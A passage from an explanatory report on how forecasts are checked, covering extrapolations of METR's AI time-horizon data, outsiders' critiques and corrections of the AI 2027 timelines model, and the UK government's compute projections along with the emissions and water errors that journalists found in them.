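Under this assumption, the doubling time starts at 3.6 months and falls by a tenth of a month every month. It is 2.4 months after one year, 1.2 after two, and zero after three. A month before the doubling time reaches zero, the horizon would be about 230 million work years and would be doubling every three days. Nobody could measure that horizon, since METR defines it by how long people take to do tasks, and there are no tasks of that length to time. The equation is useful only for dates well before that point.

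The choice between steady and shrinking doubling times matters more for distant targets. Shrinking doubling times bring forward the date for a one-work-month horizon by less than a month, but they shorten the forecast for 125 work years from 47 months to 27. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* shows the same pattern with curves fitted to METR's data on models up to late 2025. An accelerating curve reached a one-month horizon ten months earlier than steady doubling did, and a 125-year horizon 31 months earlier. Steady doubling, two accelerating curves and a curve that levels off all fitted the data about equally well, but the curve that levels off almost never reached a one-month horizon.

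The AI 2027 forecast assumed that doubling times would shrink, and Kwa reports that the setting for them in the later AI Futures Model can move its date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The assumption is worth taking seriously because someone who can manage a one-year project may need few new skills to manage a two-year one, and AI that speeds up AI research should shorten the wait for the next improvement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has been 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI. Under the 10% assumption, progress after one year would be 1.5 times as fast, at the bottom of that interval.

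But one acceleration at one company doesn't show that every future doubling will be shorter. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and also cites economists who attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending. METR found that steady doubling fitted models from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a curve that becomes infinite at a set date. The reanalysis also tried such a curve, but the data gave no information about the date. A user who adopts the 10% is therefore relying mostly on belief.

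Growth could also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January update, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once developers spent a sizable share of their compute on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and could no longer raise that share quickly. METR's November figure showed no such slowdown. If the slowdown comes after another year and the doubling time returns to seven months, the horizon reaches a work year in about 32 months.

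All these structures extend a trend far beyond the data. A work year, about 2,000 hours, is 74 times the longest horizon METR has reported, 27 hours. METR's earlier set of about 230 tasks included none longer than 30 hours, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on it were unreliable. Even within the tested range, multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows whether difficulty also rises unevenly between 27 hours and 2,000.

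### Benchmark tasks and real work

A horizon of 2,000 hours would not mean that AI could do any job for a year. METR's tasks are self-contained, mostly concern software, and have answers that a computer can score. The people METR timed didn't know the project in advance, so it compares their times to those of a new hire or freelancer. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points to other differences from real jobs that METR lists, such as the lack of other agents to work with and the light penalties for mistakes, and concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers.

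That goes too far, because AI is also improving on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' estimated success rate on the company's research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to each month's results, with the two groups treated as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months.

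Starting from 2.2 hours with that doubling time, the forecast reaches a work year in 49 months, in late 2030. The date is rough because it rests on only two groups of tasks and OpenAI may have estimated human time differently from METR. Still, replacing benchmark results with results from real work more than doubles the wait. Combining OpenAI's 2.2 hours with METR's 3.6-month doubling time would give 35 months, but that is one of the contradictory mixtures described above.

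The gap is wider at higher success rates. Naam calculates that AI is 80% reliable on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for faulty instructions and tools. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times longer. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends would predict. If so, the gap keeps widening, and subtracting a fixed number of doublings won't correct a benchmark forecast. OpenAI's agents also did much better at some kinds of work than others, succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run its models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

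### Reporting the result

The single run that gave 22 months doesn't show how uncertain that estimate is. Adding a third input, the change in length from one doubling to the next, turns the nine runs into 27. Each doubling can be 10% shorter than the last, the same length, or 10% longer. The shortest forecast is 15 months, the median is 29 and the longest is 72. Ten of the 27 forecasts are under two years, and eight are over three. These counts are probabilities only if the user thinks all 27 combinations are equally likely, which few people would.

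Cotra's January 2026 forecast shows how to publish a range with a stated basis. Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March, METR had measured about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative. METR's November figure of 27 hours came from harder tasks, but it is close to the original median, so the noisy March measurement would have been a poor reason to discard the range.

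In the worked example, AI reaches a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours on METR's software tasks between early 2028 and late 2032, and the middle run gets there in spring 2029. The scenario assumes a horizon of 12 to 62 hours in November 2026, a first doubling that takes 3.6 to 7 months, and later doublings that each take up to 10% more or less time than the one before. The pace of doubling affects the date most. The scenario does not cover real work, where measured horizons are much shorter.

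## Checking a published model: what outsiders found in the AI 2027 forecast

The assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last comes from the model behind AI 2027. Outsiders have probably tested that model more thoroughly than any other public forecast of AI progress. The AI Futures Project released the program in April 2025, and by the end of June a physicist had published a long list of its faults. The project paid the physicist for the errors it accepted, disputed the other criticisms, and replaced the model before the end of the year.

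### What the project released

AI 2027 is a story with research supplements, and the one on timing, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), drew the most scrutiny. It estimates when an AI company will first have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The AI must also use little enough compute that the company could run 30 such agents for every human research engineer on 5% of its compute.

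The AI Futures Project published the code for its AI 2027 forecast, about 300 lines, so anyone could change an input and rerun the simulation. According to its *About Us* page, the project also offers critics $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing the team's mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario.

The simpler of the two methods extends METR's trend in time horizons. It starts from 15 minutes, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 80% success, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. Each forecaster then guesses what horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's central guess was 10 years and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. The program draws most inputs at random from ranges and picks a shape for the curve. With Lifland's settings, each doubling takes as long as the last in 45% of runs, 10% less time in another 45%, and 10% more in the rest.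 Finally, the program adds a few months for making the AI fast and cheap, and shortens the timeline to account for AI helping with the research.

The time horizon must double about 16 times to grow from 15 minutes to 10 work years. If each doubling takes 4.5 months, the growth takes 73 months and ends in spring 2031. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the growth takes 37 months and ends in spring 2028. Neither date includes any speedup from AI helping with AI research.

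The second method estimates when AI will match the best human on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, and then adds months for each ability it would still lack. Lifland allowed about 18 months for longer tasks and roughly 25 for everything else, such as handling large codebases, working without automatic feedback and becoming cheap enough.

With Lifland's inputs, the first method gave a median of August 2027 and the second gave December 2028. Professional forecasters from FutureSearch used the second method and got 2032. Lifland's own forecast, after he allowed for factors outside the models, was 2030.

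### A curve that becomes infinite

The physicist, who writes as titotal, published the critique in June 2025 and mainly criticized the accelerating curve. The write-up described the curve in a sentence and gave no equation, so titotal worked one out. As in the worked example, the horizon becomes infinite after a fixed time, here 45 months (January 2029), regardless of the AI's starting horizon or the horizon a superhuman coder needs.

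The forecasters had given most inputs a range but fixed the 10%, so their simulations didn't show how much the results depended on it. To show how little the data constrained the choice, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. The curves matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one had become infinite and the other had reached a horizon of a few months.

The AI Futures Project answered in full in December 2025, in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. It conceded that its original reasoning about the curve was underdeveloped and that one argument was wrong. The project had argued that acceleration was more likely because companies were releasing models sooner after training them, but a shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it is.

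The AI 2027 forecasters still defend the accelerating curve, and now think they should have given it a probability above 45%. METR measures a task by how long it takes people, so an AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length has an infinite horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, doublings must get shorter at some point. The forecasters also rely on the argument, mentioned earlier, that doubling the length of an already long project takes few new skills.

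The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration begins. Lifland's intuition is that it begins at tasks of weeks to months, while the April 2025 program applied it from 15 minutes. He tested this by guessing how hard various jumps in task length would be, without looking at what the guesses implied. They implied that each doubling was about 7% easier than the last when he compared jumps measured in hours with jumps measured in weeks, and 30% easier when he compared weeks with years. He concluded that his curve was too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones, but he found no better curve that was equally simple. He kept it for the next model, with a central value of 8%.

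### Starting from 15 nanoseconds

A Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the forecast's code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, and the median moved only to 2035.

The change adds about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at 4.5 months each. When doubling times shrink instead, the extra doublings add only eight months with Lifland's central settings, because the program puts them at the end, when each doubling takes less than a month.

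The project replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because the pace of doubling depends on how capable the AI is rather than on the date. If a user halves the starting horizon to 7.5 minutes, the released program delays the superhuman coder by about three and a half weeks. On the project's reading, the halving adds a doubling at the start that takes five months.

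That is a sensible way to read the curve, but the program didn't link the two inputs, so a user who changed only the starting horizon got a result that the developers wouldn't defend.

### Running the model backwards

titotal found the most consequential error by running the model for past years. The model multiplies the speed of research by a number representing help from AI, where 1 means no help. With Jurkovic's settings, the multiplier for 2022 was about 0.6, which would mean AI tools were slowing researchers down. But Jurkovic guessed that the tools of 2022 to 2024 had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

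The cause was a bug. In Lifland's settings the multiplier starts at 1.1 and reaches 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives, and the program has to fill in the values between. It took the geometric mean of the two numbers for the halfway point:

```
released code:  √(1.1 × 8.5)        = 3.06
intended:       √(0.1 × 7.5) + 1    = 1.87
```

Lifland had meant to apply the mean only to the part above 1, which is the actual speed-up. The released program therefore had AI tripling the pace of research halfway to the superhuman coder, when he had intended less than a doubling. Going back from the present by the same distance gives a multiplier of 0.40 in the released version and 1.01 in the intended one, so the error is much easier to see in the model's past values than in its future ones.

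Fixing the bug moved the median nine months later. It also made the accelerating curve fit METR's old measurements much better. The team attributes this largely to luck, since none of them had tried the model on past data before publishing. The steady curve fit the earliest measurements worse than before. Both results are weak evidence, because the past data are a single noisy trend that METR combined from several sets of tasks.

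### Where the code and the description differed

For the second method, the write-up fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores and projected that AI would match the best human around 2026. The program never used that curve. It used date ranges that each forecaster typed in, which differed from the curve's projection and from each other. Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's ended in November 2026.

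Titotal at first called this a falsehood, believing that the write-up omitted the input. The input was in a table elsewhere in the text, and titotal apologised. The project agreed that readers could have taken the curve for an input, and added a sentence explaining that the dates were informed by the curve but not derived only from it. It later dropped RE-Bench from its models and admitted that the step had been partly due to time pressure.

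The chart the project used to publicise AI 2027 was also misleading. It showed time horizons rising along an accelerating curve, which was a simplified version Lifland had drawn rather than the model's output. He ran out of time to replace it. The caption gave each doubling as 15% easier than the last, although the model used 10%. Members of the team posted new AI systems on the chart and noted that they landed near the line. The project apologised, but said the model's typical path was lower than the line in 2025, so a correct chart would have made the new systems look like stronger evidence for its view.

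### What the criticism changed

Lifland first replied, in June 2025, that the critique wouldn't move the team's overall median much, but he later edited his reply to say that it plausibly would. The project paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Their corrections, along with a few small ones by the project itself, moved the first method's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The project traces only nine months of that delay, those from the bug, directly to titotal's corrections. If the effects add up, most of the other 18 months came from Johnson, whose criticisms got far less attention.

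Some of this was already in a revised version that Lifland dated May 2025, with medians of 2029 for the first method and 2030 for the second. It gave the 10% figure a range, and in many runs it delayed the acceleration until horizons were longer. He put it on the website in June without announcing it, and apologised for that too. Titotal had already written most of the critique by then, so it mostly addressed a version the website no longer showed.

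### Whether a flawed model is worth publishing

The critique is harshest about how people used the model. In titotal's view, a rough model is fine as an intellectual exercise, but nobody should base life decisions on one that has neither a strong theory behind it nor a good match with data. It is better to choose plans that hold up however AI develops.

The project's team replies that the alternative to modelling is intuition, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot now and pays off over decades. Ignoring AI in that decision amounts to assuming that AI will arrive late. He agrees that plans should be robust, but thinks this advice is hard to follow without numbers. Extreme uncertainty could mean giving equal odds to each of the next thousand years, or giving some weight to what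 AI companies' own staff expect, and these call for very different plans.

Others in the discussion replied that a formal model can be worse than none. European politicians used a well-known economics paper on government debt to defend austerity before anyone found a spreadsheet error in it.

Both sides have a point. The model was a poor source of dates, since corrections alone moved the median by more than two years, but it helped even readers who disliked it find out what a date depends on. *The practical value of flawed models*, which praises the critique, comes from someone who had already run the program with the chance of acceleration set to about zero because the curve looked suspicious. Lifland reports that under that assumption a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 becomes much less likely, though the probability is still above 10% if the rest of the model holds. Zvi Mowshowitz observes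 in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that posting a long wrong answer and then listening is the way to get criticism this thorough.

In November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note to the AI 2027 website that 2027 was the team's single most likely year, not its median. A month later it added a warning to the timelines write-up that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

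### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Model replaced both methods at the end of December 2025. With Lifland's inputs it put the superhuman coder in 2032, about three to five years later than the first method had. The range depends on whether one compares it with the old model's steady or accelerating curve. The project broke down the five-year difference, which uses the accelerating one:

| What changed | Delay |
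|---|---|
| New estimates of inputs, mostly for time horizons | About 1 year |
| AI speeds up research less before it fully automates coding | About 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | About 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as researchers | About 1 year |

New data account for little of this. Time horizons at 80% success had grown more slowly than the team expected, which explains 0.6 of a year. The team itself says the rest comes mainly from how it models research.

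The critics' share is harder to separate because the two-year row includes both the bug that titotal exposed and an error that the project reports finding in its own assumptions. The old model ignored that new ideas become harder to find, so it implied that if AI doubled researchers' output, software would keep improving twice as fast forever. The project also credits titotal with less direct influence, for example on its decision to look much more closely at how simulations behave over time. The new simulations start in 2012, so anyone can compare them with the past.

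In April 2025, Lifland pushed his own median back to 2030 because he suspected that the models contained mistakes he didn't know about. By December, he thought 2030 looked more accurate than the models' earlier dates.

### METR's simpler rebuild

After a much larger model replaced the flawed one, it was unclear whether the result depended on the added complexity. Thomas Kwa of METR tested this in February 2026 with the eight-parameter model described earlier. The work took him about 15 hours. His summary gives a median date of late 2032 for AI to automate more than 99% of AI research, though a later line says mid-2032.

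The biggest thing Kwa left out of his model was the time horizon. The AI Futures Model starts from that measure, so the dispute about the curve applies to it too. Kwa thought the measure was too poorly defined to settle how fast doubling times shrink. His model starts from the share of research work that AI can already do, which he estimated at 25% to 50% in January 2026. If people do everything else and are always the slowest part, research runs 1 ÷ (1 − share) times as fast as it would without AI. That is between 1.3 and 2 times as fast for those shares, and 100 times as fast at 99%.

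He left out research taste and full automation, and he assumed that AI's work on one task can't make up for a shortage of people on another. He chose these assumptions to be conservative. However, his equations also let extra compute make up for scarce researchers more easily than the larger model does, which makes them less conservative in that respect.

The similar dates are some reassurance about the larger model, but the two models are not independent. Kwa built his from the AI Futures Model's components and took his inputs partly from other forecasts, so both would contain any mistake common to the field. He also doubts that anyone can test his model on past data as titotal tested the earlier one, because it mainly describes AI's effect on AI research, and AI did very little of that research before 2025.

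### The forecasts of 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved later for most of 2025, then earlier again in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount.

The AI 2027 team also graded its own forecast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in AI 2027. The team raised that figure to about 75% in July and put it at 70% to 90% by August. At 75% of the scenario's pace, coding would be fully automated in mid-2027.

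The August update changed the method more than the dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that relying on time horizons has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear which horizon, if any, corresponds to full automation, and people disagree so strongly about acceleration that their forecasts differ vastly. Kwa and titotal had raised similar objections. The project now gives most weight to coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers, and also uses AI companies' revenue.

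The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the gain above 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's central estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a gain that doubles every five months, and an uplift of 20 at full automation. The gain must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and this puts full automation of coding in spring 2028. If present uplift were only 1.04, which he treats as roughly a lower bound, the same calculation would give spring 2030.

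Kokotajlo was struck that methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because one person chose the inputs for all three methods, and the update acknowledges that he and his colleagues may have unknowingly leaned towards their existing views.

| Published | Forecast | Median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | First method, Lifland's inputs | Superhuman coder in August 2027 |
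| April 2025 | Second method, Lifland's inputs | Superhuman coder in December 2028 |
| May 2025 | Both methods, revised | Superhuman coder in 2029 and 2030 |
| December 2025 | First method with outsiders' corrections | Superhuman coder in November 2029 |
| December 2025 | AI Futures Model, Lifland's inputs | Superhuman coder in 2032 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's own view | Full automation of coding in mid-2028 |

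The rows are not strictly comparable because full automation of coding is a somewhat lower bar than a superhuman coder, and since August the project's dates have assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The team's November update, published after METR's report on Anthropic, moved the dates earlier again. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but, unlike the project, thought that AI able to replace every human AI researcher would probably not arrive in 2027.

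These earlier dates don't show that the April 2025 model was right, because both of its original curves were too fast. Running its inputs forward to November 2026, before counting any help from AI, gives an 80% horizon of about five and a half hours on the steady curve and about 12 hours on the accelerating one. METR's November figure converts to a little under four hours, though it comes from harder tasks and the conversion is rough.

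### What depended on the code

Outsiders could object to the accelerating curve without the code, because one sentence in the write-up was enough for anyone who could sum a series. They needed the code to find the bug. As the project admits, the write-up didn't specify precisely how the speed-up from AI was supposed to grow, so only the code could reveal that it grew too early. Even with the code, titotal could see that the result was implausible, but Lifland had to explain what he had meant before it was clear that the result was an accident.

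The code that drew the publicity chart wasn't in the release, so although titotal told the team for weeks that the line didn't match the model, he couldn't find out why. Months later the project discovered that its drawing code had applied the 15% to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm instead of each doubling of the horizon, so the curve didn't match the caption.

Access to the code didn't bring the AI 2027 team and titotal closer on acceleration. The team gave acceleration more weight after the exchange, while titotal had found no good reason to believe in the forecast's particular curve. Measurements of much longer tasks might settle the disagreement, but Kokotajlo worries that METR will soon be unable to afford them, because timing people costs more on longer tasks.

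The checking also depended on one person's spare time, and the RAND study found that few people in the field do such work. The project published its full account of the errors about eight months after the forecast, long after the early rush of visitors to its website.

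## Checking a forecast whose model is withheld: the UK government's AI compute projections

Titotal could find the bug in the AI 2027 forecast because the AI Futures Project had released its code. When the UK government projected the country's demand for AI compute, it published the results and a written description of the model, but not the model itself. A journalist still caught a very large error in the emissions forecast using one multiplication and one division, but outsiders could not find out what had caused it.

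### The projections and the 5GW gap

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) in July 2025. It commits up to £2 billion by 2030, more than half of it to make the government's AI supercomputing service 20 times larger. Most of the projections behind the plan came from the consultancy McKinsey. DSIT (2025) reported in a contract notice that it paid £204,000 for a model that would show whether the UK had a gap in capacity, "where and for what". McKinsey had under two months to build it. DSIT has no duty to let the public run the model, whereas the Treasury had such a duty for its own model before 2011.

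In an evidence annex to the roadmap, DSIT (2025) gave the results in gigawatts (GW), the power that the computers draw. One gigawatt runs about a million high-end AI chips. The UK used 1.8GW in 2024, and McKinsey projected three scenarios each for demand and supply:

| GW in 2035 | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for AI compute | 5.0 | 7.2 | 11.2 |
| Demand for other computing | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
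| Total demand | 7.4 | 9.6 | 13.6 |
| Total supply | 5.4 | 8.5 | 11.0 |

DSIT's headline was that the UK could face a gap of 5GW by 2030 without intervention. That figure is the high scenario's demand of 8.5GW minus a supply of 3.3GW. In Annex B, DSIT reports that McKinsey expects medium demand of 6.3GW, which makes the gap 3GW.

The supply figure of 3.3GW in 2030 also looks pessimistic. DSIT's chart shows 5.3GW that year in the medium supply scenario. The 3.3GW figure fits the low scenario, where growth at a constant percentage rate from 1.8GW in 2024 to 5.4GW in 2035 would give 3.3GW in 2030. With medium demand and medium supply, the 2030 gap is 1GW, a fifth of the headline gap.

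DSIT may have had a good reason for its choice, since the low supply scenario assumes that planning and grid connection delays persist, which fairly describes "without intervention". But DSIT calls the 3.3GW "base" supply without saying which of the three scenarios it means. By 2035, the nine combinations of demand and supply range from a shortage of 8.2GW to a surplus of 3.6GW, and three are surpluses.

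The public sector figures are harder to reconcile. In the medium scenario, the sector's demand rises from 0.1GW to 0.2GW by 2030. In the high scenario, DSIT reports a rise of up to 22-fold between 2024 and 2030, and it bases the twentyfold expansion of its supercomputers on that. The 22-fold rise may be in computations rather than power, and computations grow faster as chips improve. But DSIT puts the improvement in chips at 31% a year, or about fivefold over six years. Doubling the power would then give a tenfold rise, and the annex doesn't show what accounts for the rest.

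### What the annexes leave out

DSIT describes McKinsey's method in Annex B without any equations. For business use, McKinsey estimated how much firms in each industry would spend on generative AI, then divided by the cost of running a watt of computing equipment. For consumers, it multiplied the number of times a day people would use a chatbot by the compute needed each time. It projected the power needed for training from past growth in developers' training costs. On the supply side, it counted announced data centres, allowed for some never opening, and added an estimate of the UK's share of investment by the largest cloud companies. Most of the figures after 2030 are extrapolations.

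DSIT published few of the numbers used in these steps. It gave the projected fall in the UK's share of the cloud companies' investment, from 9% to 5% by 2030, but not the adoption rates, the number of chatbot conversations, the compute per conversation or the share of announced projects that McKinsey expects to fail. Many footnotes cite only an internal McKinsey analysis or "expert interviews".

One missing number, the running cost per watt, can change the result a lot. If firms spend £9.5 billion a year on AI and each watt costs £9.50 to run, their spending pays for 1GW. If a watt costs half as much, it pays for 2GW. DSIT gives £9.50 as London's cost in a separate estimate of what it would cost to train GPT-4 in the UK, but doesn't confirm that the demand model uses the same figure. The GPT-4 estimate is also doubtful because it assumes a 1GW data centre running for a year, while elsewhere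 in the annex DSIT puts the power needed to train GPT-4 at 10 to 100 megawatts, at most a tenth as much.

A second model, built with the consultancy Cambridge Econometrics, estimated the environmental effects. DSIT described it in two paragraphs in Annex C. The model takes the number of AI chips from McKinsey's projections, converts it into electricity use, and multiplies that by coefficients for emissions, water, materials and land. The July 2025 version of the annex omitted both the coefficients and the total electricity use.

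The contract papers don't show whether DSIT could have published more of McKinsey's work. DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form and Order Schedules)* (2025), the order form for the model, leaves the lists of deliverables and commercially sensitive information to separate schedules, so it is unclear whether DSIT received a program it could run or only the results.

### Carbon Brief's check

In the July annex, DSIT estimated that AI compute would cause between 0.025 and 0.142 million tonnes of CO₂ "by 2035", less than 0.05% of the UK's projected emissions. The upper figure assumed high demand and slow progress in cleaning up the electricity grid. Eight months later, Gabbatiss (2026) tested it for the climate news site Carbon Brief in *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher*.

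DSIT had printed the capacity, 11.2GW, so Gabbatiss needed only to assume how hard the data centres would work. He chose 90% of full capacity, in line with other analyses. A year has 8,760 hours:

```
electricity   = 11.2 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.9   = 88 TWh a year
CO2 per kWh   = 0.142 million tonnes ÷ 88 TWh = 1.6 grams
```

A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours (kWh). The government's emissions target for the whole grid is 50 grams per kWh by 2030. Even if the grid met that target, the data centres would emit 4.4 million tonnes a year, 31 times DSIT's highest estimate.

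Gabbatiss also calculated how little gas power would push emissions above the forecast. Gas plants emit about 0.4 million tonnes per TWh, so generating 5% of the electricity from gas would add nearly 2 million tonnes a year. DSIT's figure allows for about 35 hours of gas power a year.

The 90% was a guess, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. For 0.142 million tonnes to be consistent with 50 grams per kWh, the data centres could run for only 11 days a year. Cooling widens the gap, since the 11.2GW covers only the computers. Gabbatiss also compared DSIT's figure with planning applications, which required no assumptions about the grid. Google and other companies had given estimates for single data centres that were much higher than DSIT's figure for all of them.

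*The Government got data centre emissions wrong* (O'Brien, 2026), an editorial in the trade magazine Data Centre Review, argued that the UK needs more data centres but agreed that DSIT's numbers had looked far too low. DSIT declined to give Gabbatiss more information about its analysis. After he contacted the department, it deleted the emissions assessment and posted a note that it was updating the modelling.

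### How large the correction was

DSIT published a corrected annex on 20 April 2026. DSIT's *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026), which lists the changes, gives the new emissions range as 34 to 123 million tonnes, or 0.9% to 3.4% of the UK's projected total. DSIT attributed the change to "new analysis" and routine review, and did not mention an error.

The new range covers ten years. Dividing 123 by 0.142 gives 866, but if the old figure was for 2035 alone, that compares a decade with a year. Computer Weekly, in *DSIT gets sums badly wrong on AI datacentre carbon footprint* (2026), read the old figure as annual and put the increase at about 100 times. Bambridge (2026) reached the same factor in *UK quietly increases AI emissions forecast 100-fold*.

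Spread evenly over ten years, the new range is 3.4 to 12.3 million tonnes a year, which is 136 times the old figure at the low end and 87 times at the high end. The comparison is still rough because emissions will vary from year to year, and DSIT expects them to be falling by 2035. A proper comparison would use the 2035 figures from both projections.

The annual reading fits DSIT's original text, which compared the figure with households' yearly emissions, but not the original chart, whose caption covers 2025 to 2035. The chart's vertical axis runs to 160,000 and is labelled "Thousands CO2". If that means thousands of tonnes, a bar of 142,000 represents 142 million tonnes over the decade. Someone who read the same bar in plain tonnes would write 0.142 million.

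| How to read the July 2025 figures | Low end, change in April 2026 | High end, change in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Millions of tonnes in one year, as in the text | 136 times higher | 87 times higher |
| Millions of tonnes over ten years | 1,360 times higher | 866 times higher |
| The chart's axis, in thousands of tonnes over ten years | 1.4 times higher | 13% lower |

The explanation in the last row is probably correct. A thousandfold unit error would explain why the new range is so close to the old one with the decimal point moved. The remaining modest differences could come from DSIT's new scenarios, since it replaced nine combinations of demand and grid with four. In that case, the model was roughly right from the start and somebody copied its output wrongly into the text. DSIT hasn't confirmed this, and outsiders can't confirm it without the model's output file.

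An estimate from outside government supports the corrected scale. In *Submission to the UK government consultation*, a London School of Economics research centre's response to a parliamentary inquiry, Matikainen and Chanda (2026) put emissions from new data centres at about 12 million tonnes a year by 2035, with a highest case of 37 million. They sent it to Parliament two weeks before DSIT's correction, so they could not have copied the new range. They counted all data centres, not only those for AI, and intended only an order of magnitude. But they state their main assumptions, including that half of the 20GW of projects at an advanced stage go ahead, about 30% of capacity generates its own power, and half of that power comes from gas. A reader who expects data centres to burn more gas can see that a 95% gas share gives 17 million tonnes instead of 12.

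### The energy department's projections

DSIT projected a large new demand for electricity, but the government's climate plans didn't clearly include it. Gabbatiss reports that the government's plan for meeting its 2035 climate target described AI growth as "not factored into" its emissions projections. Ed Miliband, then energy secretary, said the modelling included new data centres in overall growth in electricity demand. Global Government Forum's *Data centres threaten UK’s ability to meet climate targets, fear MPs* (2026) reports that Toby Perkins, who chairs the House of Commons Environmental Audit Committee, wrote to Miliband because the draft carbon budget for 2038 to 2042 didn't mention data centres.

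In DSIT's high scenario, AI data centres would draw about 10GW on average in 2035, compared with an average of about 37GW for the whole country in 2025. That is too much to go unnoticed within general growth in demand. If the energy department's modelling includes anything like that amount, the department should be able to say how much, but Miliband gave no number in his answer.

The omission also affects DSIT's percentages. DSIT divided its ten-year figure by the UK's projected total emissions, which works out at roughly 3,600 million tonnes. If that total leaves AI out, AI would add up to 123 million tonnes, and UK emissions would exceed the projection by up to 3.4%.

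DSIT's method has a related weakness. DSIT multiplies each scenario's electricity use by emissions per kWh, and its corrected annex (DSIT, 2025) gives a different source for the emissions figures in each scenario. The low scenario uses a pathway from the Climate Change Committee, the government's official adviser. The medium scenario uses the energy department's standard factors, and the high scenario uses "Falling Short", a pathway from the body that runs the electricity system.

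DSIT's projections build in the assumption that the grid gets cleaner at the chosen pace however much electricity AI uses. The toy model discussed earlier has the same problem, because efficiency keeps growing threefold a year even after compute slows. In practice, extra demand could keep gas plants running for longer. The consultancy Aurora Energy Research, which Gabbatiss quotes, expects carbon-intensive power to meet the extra demand if renewables and networks don't keep up. DSIT's fourth scenario, which combines the highest AI demand with the Climate Change Committee's clean grid, would change most if demand affected how quickly the grid got cleaner.

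### The water figure

Another projection in the corrected annex fails a simple check. DSIT projects that AI compute in the UK will consume between 0.1 and 0.5 trillion cubic metres of water in 2035. The top of that range is nearly twice the UK's annual rainfall of roughly 0.28 trillion cubic metres, based on a little over a metre of rain falling on about 244,000 square kilometres of land.

The check that Gabbatiss used on emissions also works for water. Half a trillion cubic metres is 500 trillion litres, or about 5,700 litres for each of the 88 billion kWh. Evaporating about 1.5 litres carries away the heat from one kWh, so the figure is several thousand times too high. DSIT says most of the water is for cooling, so water used by power stations can't explain the difference.

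The July annex projected that AI in the UK alone would withdraw 1.6 trillion cubic metres of water by 2035. The line before it gave a useful comparison, an estimate that AI worldwide would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres in 2027. In the corrected version, DSIT dropped the worldwide figure and kept a UK projection in the trillions. Bambridge reported the new water range as an increase on the old forecast without testing either.

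The most likely explanation is another thousandfold error. Dividing by a thousand gives 0.1 to 0.5 billion cubic metres, but if that were one year's use, the upper figure would still mean 5.7 litres per kWh, almost four times the amount needed for evaporative cooling. The caption on DSIT's chart may explain the remaining excess, because it describes the water use as cumulative from 2025 to 2035.

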